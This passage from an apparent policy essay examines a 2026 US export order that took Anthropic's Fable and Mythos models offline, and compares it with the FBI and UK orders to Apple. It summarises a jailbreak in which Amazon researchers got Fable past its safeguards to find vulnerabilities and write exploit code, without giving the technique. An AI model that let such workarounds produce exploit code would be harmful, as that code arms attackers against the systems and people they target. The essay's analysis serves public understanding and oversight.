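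Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and said only that there was a "national security threat".

Anthropic let the deadline pass. At 5:21 p.m. it received the letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatening civil and criminal penalties if the company gave foreigners access without a licence. Amodei realised that the order effectively meant taking the models offline, and called Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

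### How serious the jailbreak was

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used one to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from its smallest line.

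Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that a system's defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It described Anthropic's models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and warned that the order took them away from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reported nearly 80 signatories, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) soon reported nearly 150. Many of them presumably wanted to use the models themselves, but they would also have had to deal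 with the attacks if Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared.

The administration's main public defender was David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the government had acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". Bessent reportedly told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

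Officials had a better argument than Amazon's report alone suggests. A trick that gets a harmless request past a filter may also work for a harmful one, which matters more when the model behind the filter is unusually good at hacking. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That would explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone even though that model could do everything described in Amazon's report.

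Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon had got past the filters only on harmless requests within that margin. Engineers can test such a claim, but they need more than 90 minutes. A U.S. official said the government had run its own tests but gave no results. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading.

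The public evidence so far favours Anthropic on this jailbreak. It doesn't show that officials acted in bad faith, since they had to decide quickly about a model whose abilities its own maker had called dangerous. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth made that harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

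### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods and "technology". The latter includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item.

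The bureau ordinarily makes new rules in public and invites comments. An "is informed" letter lets it skip that process and privately tell one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

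The legal provisions cited for the order did not fit it well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two. One is a rule about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, though the letter didn't say what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The other is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed that provision's consultation and public-notice procedure. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether other models had the same capability and who had tested them.

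The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Canada.

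The rule therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that the rule might bar some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He also thought such controls would eventually make it very hard for American AI companies to hire from abroad.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not sign off on "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau therefore needs fewer approvals to ban something than to grant an exception. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau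 had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Someone who uses Fable over the internet sends questions to a server and gets answers back, but never receives the model's weights or source code. The order covers ordinary users only if that exchange counts as releasing controlled technology.

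The Harvard Law Review considers this a big stretch. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct something like the original source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law already covered them.

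The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's capabilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this to Claude. But distillation takes a lot of work. So does recovering source code from object code, and the possibility of doing that has not been enough to bring object code under the deemed-export rule.

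A more promising argument for the government is that some answers are controlled technology. If Fable explained how to build a hacking tool that the regulations cover, the explanation might count as information necessary to develop the tool. This would justify controlling such answers, but most people were asking Fable for other things. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

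Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Both can be right, because the order had a much stronger legal basis for controlling which employees could handle the weights, which is close to what export law normally does, than for controlling who could chat with the model. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

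The legal argument was weak, but that did little to help Anthropic at the time. The company obeyed the order rather than defy it and risk prosecution, so its customers lost the models that night, however a judge might later have ruled.

### Why Americans lost access too

The order did not stop American citizens from using Fable inside the United States. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, found no law that would clearly have let the government ban domestic use directly. The main emergency-powers statute requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and it exempts "informational materials". The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them withdraw them. No agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a medicine.

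Americans lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its only safe course was to shut out everyone. Lutnick had said he wanted everyone shut out, so the government used a power over foreigners to get a domestic shutdown it probably could not have ordered.

A developer could prepare for another such order by checking its users' nationality in advance. Its American customers would then keep their access, though they would lose some privacy. But the checks would also make such orders easier for a government to issue. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry, and they would have less reason to hurry if only foreigners were cut off.

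### The terms for getting the models back

By Sunday 14 June Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, trying to show that the company had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency said its changes weren't good enough. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer knows how to build.

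Anthropic's more modest solution was to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work than the old one. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described their view accurately, it is hard to see why the old safeguards warranted an emergency order.

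The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to:

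- to look for security risks proactively and deal with them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

In its own, longer account of its commitments, Anthropic says it will give government evaluators early access to a new model and its safeguards when the model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security. It will assign staff to work with the evaluators and provide computing power for their tests. It will also show the government its reports on malicious users before publishing them. The company had been doing some of this voluntarily for nearly two years, so not all of it resulted from the order.

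The June order shows that a government able to halt a model can bargain for changes to it. Officials kept the model offline until Anthropic had changed its safeguards to their satisfaction, and they obtained a role in future models. They never altered Claude's weights or code themselves.

The government got a narrow change, which Anthropic described publicly and which was probably harmless apart from the extra interruptions. But a government could use the same method to ask for something worse, such as slanted answers about an election, and could require the developer to keep it secret. Lutnick's public explanation was vague enough to cover many kinds of request. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute required that approval.

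The possibility of another order also gives officials influence over Anthropic, even if they never issue one. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would want to know whether the government might turn off the company's best products again, so Anthropic had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

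### OpenAI's government-approved customers

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. On 26 June it announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that there were about 20 of these customers and that OpenAI did not name any. OpenAI said it expected to release the model more widely within weeks and did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

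The review was officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials had not finished working out the procedure. OpenAI had also just seen its main rival lose two models in one evening. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" to limit models whose developers didn't follow the path in the executive order. One person familiar with the June events had predicted this effect to Axios, calling the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

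Approving customers gives officials finer control than halting a model. They can leave out a company whose owner has criticised the President, or favour one whose owner has donated to him, and most people will never notice because the model is still running. There is no evidence that they did either with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the list was secret, which would have made it hard to find out. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

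Competition between developers offered less protection than it had in the Pentagon dispute, when the government could buy from OpenAI and so had less reason to force Anthropic to supply it. This time officials wanted to limit what other people could use, so a second American supplier was just another company they could ask to restrict access.

### What allied countries lost

The order made no exception for allies. It covered the staff of the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, as well as hospitals and businesses that had begun using the model. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced AI model while British researchers were studying it. French politicians from the far right to the far left called for more independence from American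 technology.

Many of them described the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Christakis criticises Washington's behaviour but thinks they misread the order, because the government had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, and Americans lost access too. In his view, the order singled out foreigners because export law distinguishes them from Americans. That distinction was a poor guide to danger, since it excluded a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. He is probably right about the motive, but the order excluded the hospital's team whatever its motive. The partial release on 26 June also favoured American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

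In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the Surrey academics Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's defence against hackers, and that the June order proved the producing country can take that access away without notice. Customers usually have no contractual remedy, because the supplier is obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the danger lies mostly in the future, since basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

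Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, an ally, still spent heavily on building its own system, Galileo, because no American assurance could be completely credible. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind it, and the cost of keeping up multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think that all but a few countries should give up matching the leaders and combine several partial protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computing power for running models, regional projects, better basic security, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

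Open-weight models offer the most direct protection against an order like June's, because nobody can switch off a copy that a government already has on its own machines. But they are weaker. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards turned off, reached step 28.5. China could also stop its companies from releasing later versions, so a country that relied on Chinese models would keep its old copy but might not get a better one.

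An ally could get stronger protection by running its own copy of an American model, as the Pentagon does. But the developer would have to send the weights abroad, and Washington has a much better legal case for controlling the export of weights than for controlling answers to prompts, so it could refuse permission at the start. It would find it hard to take the copy back later.

### Proposals for a process set by law

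On the night the models went offline, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should have the power to block models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days earlier, where he also asked for third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism.

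Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals then before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July, co-sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, defined catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A numerical threshold like this is useful against coercion because a court can check whether the facts come close to it. Trahan has since revised the bill,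 and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it too relies on independent organisations to do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Putting the rules in a statute would make the process more open. It would also give the government a chance to reject each new advanced model before release, whereas in June officials had to find a reason to intervene afterwards.

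The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Most of the measures would take 18 months to begin, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, before most of the testing system meant to inform those orders was in place.

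Congress could guard against coercion by requiring the government to go to court before it blocks a model. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to show a judge Amazon's report in June, and Anthropic could have answered that even a model from its smallest line wrote the same exploit code.

But a regulator that must prove its case first may act too late, and a developer has an interest in making the case hard to prove. A reasonable compromise might let the government halt a model for a few days on its own and require a court's approval after that. This would limit the damage from a mistaken or vindictive order without making officials wait for a hearing during an emergency.

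Even under a new statute, the Commerce Department could presumably keep sending "is informed" letters against AI models whenever the new process seemed too slow or too demanding, unless Congress also limited such letters. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems. Rep. Lieu's office presents the bill as protection against AI systems that malfunction or escape human control. It would help with that, but it would also ensure that a developer could carry out a government order to halt.

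For now, the administration prefers voluntary agreements. In September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan as a self-regulatory framework. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor's findings could make a false alarm easier to expose, but the Commerce Department can still send another letter without consulting an auditor.

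## Two orders to Apple: the FBI in 2016 and the British government from 2025

Well before governments tried to change AI models through the companies that control them, they tried this with other products. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the security of a dead terrorist's iPhone. In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep a way to access its customers' encrypted backups. Apple fought both orders. No court has yet heard both sides and ruled on whether either order was lawful.

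### Why Apple's signature matters

An iPhone runs only operating-system software that Apple has signed. To sign a file, Apple computes a code from it with a secret key, and the phone checks the code with a matching public key before running the file. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails. This stops thieves and spies from loading their own software, and it makes Apple the only company that can change how the phone's security works.

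A government that can force Apple to sign software can therefore change any iPhone, and it could change nearly all of them through an ordinary update. The phone can verify that a signature is genuine, but not that Apple's engineers gave it willingly. A corrigible model that accepts whatever arrives through its developer's channels has the same limitation.

Apple had given up some of its other powers over customers' phones. On older versions of iOS, its operating system, it could extract data from a locked phone without the passcode. It routinely did so when investigators brought a warrant and a court order, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016). Apple then redesigned iOS so that it could no longer extract the data. It kept the power to sign software, which it needs to send out repairs, and in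 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple use that power.

### The software the FBI wanted

On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI seized the iPhone 5c that Farook used for work. His employer, the county's health department, owned the phone and agreed to a search. Investigators already had the phone's backups from iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The latest dated from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack, and the FBI suspected that Farook had turned backups off to hide something.

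The phone had a numeric passcode. After several wrong guesses, iOS makes the user wait before trying again, for up to an hour after the ninth. If the owner has turned on the setting, iOS destroys the encryption key after the tenth. The FBI couldn't copy the data and guess on a faster computer, because decryption also needs a key built into the phone.

Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) on 16 February. It required Apple's help to accomplish three things:

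- turn off the automatic erasure;
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand;
- remove the delays that iOS adds between guesses.

The order would have made the phone's passcode easy to guess without changing the encryption. The phone's hardware takes about 80 milliseconds per guess, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or every six-digit code in less than a day.

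Government lawyers had drafted the order narrowly. The software would run in the phone's temporary memory and carry the phone's unique identifier, so it would not work on any other device. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its premises while the FBI sent guesses remotely, and it could propose a different method if the government agreed. But Pym signed the order the same day the government applied for it, without hearing from Apple. Apple then had five business days to object.

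### The All Writs Act

No statute required phone makers to unlock phones, so the government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders to help them exercise powers they already have, provided the orders fit established legal principles. Pym's court had already issued a search warrant for the phone, and the government presented Apple's help as a way to carry out that warrant.

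In the leading case, from 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the New York Telephone Company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled from phones in a suspected gambling operation. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order burdened it, and whether the investigators needed its help.

To argue closeness and necessity, the government relied mostly on Apple's exclusive control of the iPhone. The government's lawyers wrote that Apple wasn't remote from the case, because its own software was blocking the search and it "has positioned itself to be essential" to getting into its devices. They also argued that nobody else could help, since the phone would reject any software without Apple's signature. On burden, they said that it was not unreasonable to require a company to write code when that is part of its regular business, and that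 the government would pay reasonable costs.

A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer. If only the developer can change a model, it is clearly close to any case involving the model, and its help is necessary. Sole control, which developers adopt for security, makes them easier to compel under this test. But a court can use the Act only to support another proceeding, such as a warrant. An official who just wanted a model to behave differently would need another law, perhaps the Defense Production Act.

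### Apple's objections

On 25 February, Apple asked the court to cancel the order. It estimated that the work, including documentation and testing, would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks (MacRumors, *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order*, 2016). Apple said that if similar orders followed, it would have to create full-time jobs in a new "hacking" department.

A month's work by ten engineers is, by itself, a small burden for one of the richest companies in the world. Apple's better argument was that one order would lead to others, and the government's own application supported this by citing several earlier orders that had made Apple open older iPhones. A judge would have had to decide whether the burden of one order includes the burden of the later orders it would lead to. The 1977 case doesn't clearly answer this, because the telephone company in that case already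 had the equipment to record dialled numbers and used it in its ordinary business.

Apple also blamed the FBI for needing its help at all. In a passage quoted by Techdirt, the company complained that investigators had the iCloud account's password changed without consulting Apple. According to Apple, this ruled out a fresh backup that might have made unlocking the phone unnecessary.

In its motion, quoted in Digital Trends' *Apple files a motion to vacate the FBI's request*, Apple argued that the order violated its First Amendment rights "against compelled speech". American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. Apple said that its code expressed a view about protecting customers' data, and that the government was making it write code expressing the opposite view. This argument is a bit strained for a file that hardly anyone would read and that was meant only to switch off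 a timer. It applies better to Apple's signature on the file, because a company that signs software vouches for it.

An AI developer might have a stronger compelled-speech claim than Apple did. If a government ordered a developer to make its model praise a policy, the company would have to deliver the government's message to millions of people. The government could reply that a model's answers aren't the company's speech, a question courts have yet to settle.

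### A contrary ruling in New York, then a withdrawal

On 29 February, four days after Apple's motion, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn ruled for the company in a different case. The government had applied the previous October for an order requiring Apple to open a drug suspect's iPhone, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. Instead of signing the order, Orenstein asked whether the All Writs Act gave him the power to issue it.

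Orenstein decided that it did not. Congress had considered what help communications companies must give investigators and had not imposed this duty, so in his view a court could not use a general law to impose it. He also found that Apple would have won on the three considerations from 1977. The Brooklyn case was easier for the government than San Bernardino because the phone ran an older version of iOS that Apple could open without writing new software. But the ruling didn't bind Pym, as the government had pointed out in advance.

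Pym never had to choose, because the government stopped needing Apple's help. On 21 March it asked her to postpone a hearing because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone, according to a case summary by Choi (2017). A week later the government reported that it had the data, and on 29 March Pym cancelled her order. In April the government also dropped the Brooklyn case after someone gave investigators the passcode.

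The government had told the court in February that only Apple could help, and this proved wrong within six weeks. By withdrawing, the government also avoided the risk that an appeals court would agree with Orenstein. A government that chooses when to bring and drop its cases can preserve a doubtful power for years, because a company negotiating in private can't be sure a court would reject that power.

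Government lawyers had mentioned in a March filing that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key, so that the FBI could do the work itself. The government had obtained a court order in 2013 for the encryption key of Lavabit, an email provider. With Apple's signing key, the government could have changed other iPhones without telling anyone at the company.

### Britain's secret notice

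The British case began under a different kind of law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice". The notice requires the company to develop and maintain the means to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company has applied. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that reading a customer's data still takes a separate warrant. The company can ask the Home Secretary for a review, which involves a technical board and a judicial commissioner, and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases. It needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

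The British order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' backups and photos in its data centres, so it can decrypt this data when police have a warrant. With the setting turned on, only the customer's own devices hold the keys to most of it. As in the FBI case, Apple had given up its ability to unlock the data but could still sign software updates for the devices. To read these accounts, it would have to get the keys back from the devices, presumably by sending them an update.

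The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received a notice the month before demanding a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, which had no known precedent in a major democracy. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that later court documents described the order as covering iCloud customers anywhere in the world and requiring Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable". These documents are good evidence of what the notice contained, but they are not an official admission, because the tribunal planned to hear the case on "assumed facts" that the government neither confirmed nor denied.

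Apple stopped offering the setting to new British customers later that February. Those who already had it would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline by November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

Computer Weekly says Apple withdrew the setting rather than complying with the order, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks Apple effectively complied. Both descriptions are partly right. Apple didn't build a way into encrypted accounts, but it now holds the keys for British customers who would otherwise have chosen the setting, and it can open their backups under a warrant. The government got much of what it wanted inside Britain without Apple having to write new software.

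Apple could make this choice because Britain is a foreign market, where it can leave out one feature and keep selling phones. An AI developer could similarly withdraw a model from a foreign country that demanded changes to it, but not from its home country, where its staff and servers are.

### The fight over secrecy

When Apple appealed in early 2025, the Home Office asked the tribunal to conceal the case completely, keeping even the 14 March hearing off the court's public list. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called this "a truly extraordinary step" and listed the hearing without the parties' names. On 7 April they ruled that publishing the parties' names and the subject of the case would not damage national security, but they did not say whether a notice existed.

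The government refused to confirm the notice for another 19 months. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, sided with the Home Office over a freedom-of-information request about it in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). A security minister declined to answer a question in Parliament.

The tribunal confirmed that the notice existed on 19 November 2026, over the government's objection. Its judges normally accept ministers' assessments of danger to national security unless they are irrational, but this time the evidence was poor. The Times had reported that Home Office sources confirmed the order, and the government said it had investigated but found no government source for the reports. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) notes that the government gave the judges no details of the investigation and had produced no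 assessment showing that the April 2025 ruling had done any harm. The judges inferred that the government had itself authorised the briefings. They thought that anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Keenan and Basri say this was the first time a court had confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. But the notice's contents and some of the evidence about it are still secret. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), heard part of the September argument without Apple in the room. A lawyer the tribunal had appointed represented the company's interests instead. Apple therefore can't answer everything the government tells the judges about the order.

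In 2016 Apple's chief executive published an open letter against the FBI's order on the day Pym signed it. Three days later, in a motion reproduced in *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016), government lawyers complained that the company had responded by "publicly repudiating that Order". Customers, rival companies and members of Congress could take sides before the hearing. In Britain Apple could tell customers that it was removing a feature but could not tell them about the government's order.

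The British order has a better claim to legitimacy in one respect, because Parliament passed the 2016 Act to give ministers this kind of power, whereas the FBI was stretching a law from the eighteenth century. A government spokesperson quoted by Martin said that such decisions should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The argument would be stronger if the government had told voters and Parliament what it had decided.

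A developer under a similar notice could not announce that a government had made it alter its model. Apple's customers could at least see that a setting had disappeared, but the developer's users might see no sign of the change.

### American pressure and a narrower notice

US officials objected within weeks of the Post's report. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, wrote on 25 February 2025 that she had not known about the order before the press coverage. She said that forcing a company to build such access would be an "egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. Two days later President Trump met Prime Minister Keir Starmer, and afterwards compared the order to something "you hear about with China".

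In July the Financial Times quoted a British official who expected the Home Office to have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to the protected data of American citizens. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, covering only British users. Two senior British government figures told the paper that the Americans were no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it.

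The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case on 6 October because of a "change in circumstances". Keenan suggested to Computer Weekly that Apple and the government might have reached an arrangement, or that Apple doubted it could beat a narrower order. Apple began a second case in July 2026, which makes a lasting arrangement unlikely. In it, Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than necessary. The tribunal expects to hear these arguments in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first notice.

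The American government was able to object only because the first notice leaked. Apple could not lawfully tell its own government about the notice without British permission, and Gabbard learned of it from the newspapers. Even later, the British government seems to have controlled which Americans heard the details. Two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal in 2026 that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. If so, Britain let Apple brief the officials Britain had to negotiate with, while keeping the details from some of Britain's loudest critics.

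### Whose users the objection protected

The objection appears to have protected Americans. Gabbard's announcement mentioned only them, and Vice President JD Vance had told Starmer in February that "what the British do in their own country is up to them". Vance was worried about the effect on American companies and citizens, so he had little reason to object once the Home Office had reportedly limited its demand to British users.

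Customers in other countries probably benefited too, though nobody was negotiating for them. In November 2026, a French or Indian customer could still turn on Advanced Data Protection, partly because Apple had refused to remove the setting worldwide and partly because of an agreement whose terms nobody has published.

British customers gained nothing and still can't turn the setting on. Their own government, which might have defended them against a foreign order, gave this one. It is also unclear who counts as a "British user". Privacy International, one of the groups suing the government over the notice, asks in *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* whether the term means a citizen, a resident or anyone inside the country, so an American living in London may or may not be covered.

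Apple reportedly no longer faces the worldwide demand, but it is still under an order and still can't offer British customers its strongest protection. A foreign government's objection can therefore protect a company, but only as far as that government's own interests go.

It also helps if the objecting government is powerful. Britain relies on the United States for intelligence and defence, so it had good reason to listen to American objections. When the US government switched off two Claude models in June 2026, British and French politicians protested, but the models came back because Anthropic made concessions. A developer based in America can expect much more help from the US government in resisting a British order than from Britain in resisting an American one.

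The US government also can't be relied on to oppose such orders in principle. In her letter, Gabbard objected to demands from "the United Kingdom, or any foreign country", not to American ones. Nine years earlier, the FBI had tried to make the same company weaken its product, and no foreign government played a part in stopping it comparable to the US role in the British case.

### What carries over to an AI model

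Both disputes concerned Apple's authority to modify its products. The FBI wanted Apple to alter a product, and the first British notice would probably have required the same, in each case using an update path that customers' devices trust. A government that wanted to change an AI model could make the same demand of its developer. Most users reach these models on the developer's servers, so the developer doesn't need their devices to accept an update. Outside experts who can only question a model over the internet also can't take it apart to look for changes, as they can with a software update that Apple sends to every phone.

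The comparison with Apple is weaker when changing a model requires retraining. An engineer can find and switch off the part of iOS that counts wrong passcodes, but most of a model's behaviour is spread across its weights. To remove a refusal, a developer trains the model on new examples and then has to check whether other behaviour has changed. The work may take longer than Apple's two to four weeks, and it needs people with scarce skills.

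This gives a developer some protection that Apple lacked. It could argue more convincingly that an order is too burdensome, and it could truthfully say that it can't promise the exact result a court has ordered. A secret order would also be harder to conceal if dozens of researchers had to work on it. Pym could limit Apple's software to one phone by writing the phone's identifier into her order, but no judge can be as sure that a retrained model will differ in only one respect.

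But a government often won't need the developer to retrain the model. The developer can also change the model's behaviour by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, or by adjusting the filters around it. These changes are closer to what the FBI wanted from Apple. In June 2026 Anthropic built and deployed a new filter in less than three weeks, about as long as Apple had estimated its software would take.

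A developer can also give different customers different versions, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. A government that had learned from Britain's experience would ask from the start for a change that affected only its own residents. Other governments would then have little reason to object, and the people affected by the altered model would have to rely on their own courts, if they found out about the change.

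## Pressure on employees, executives and founders

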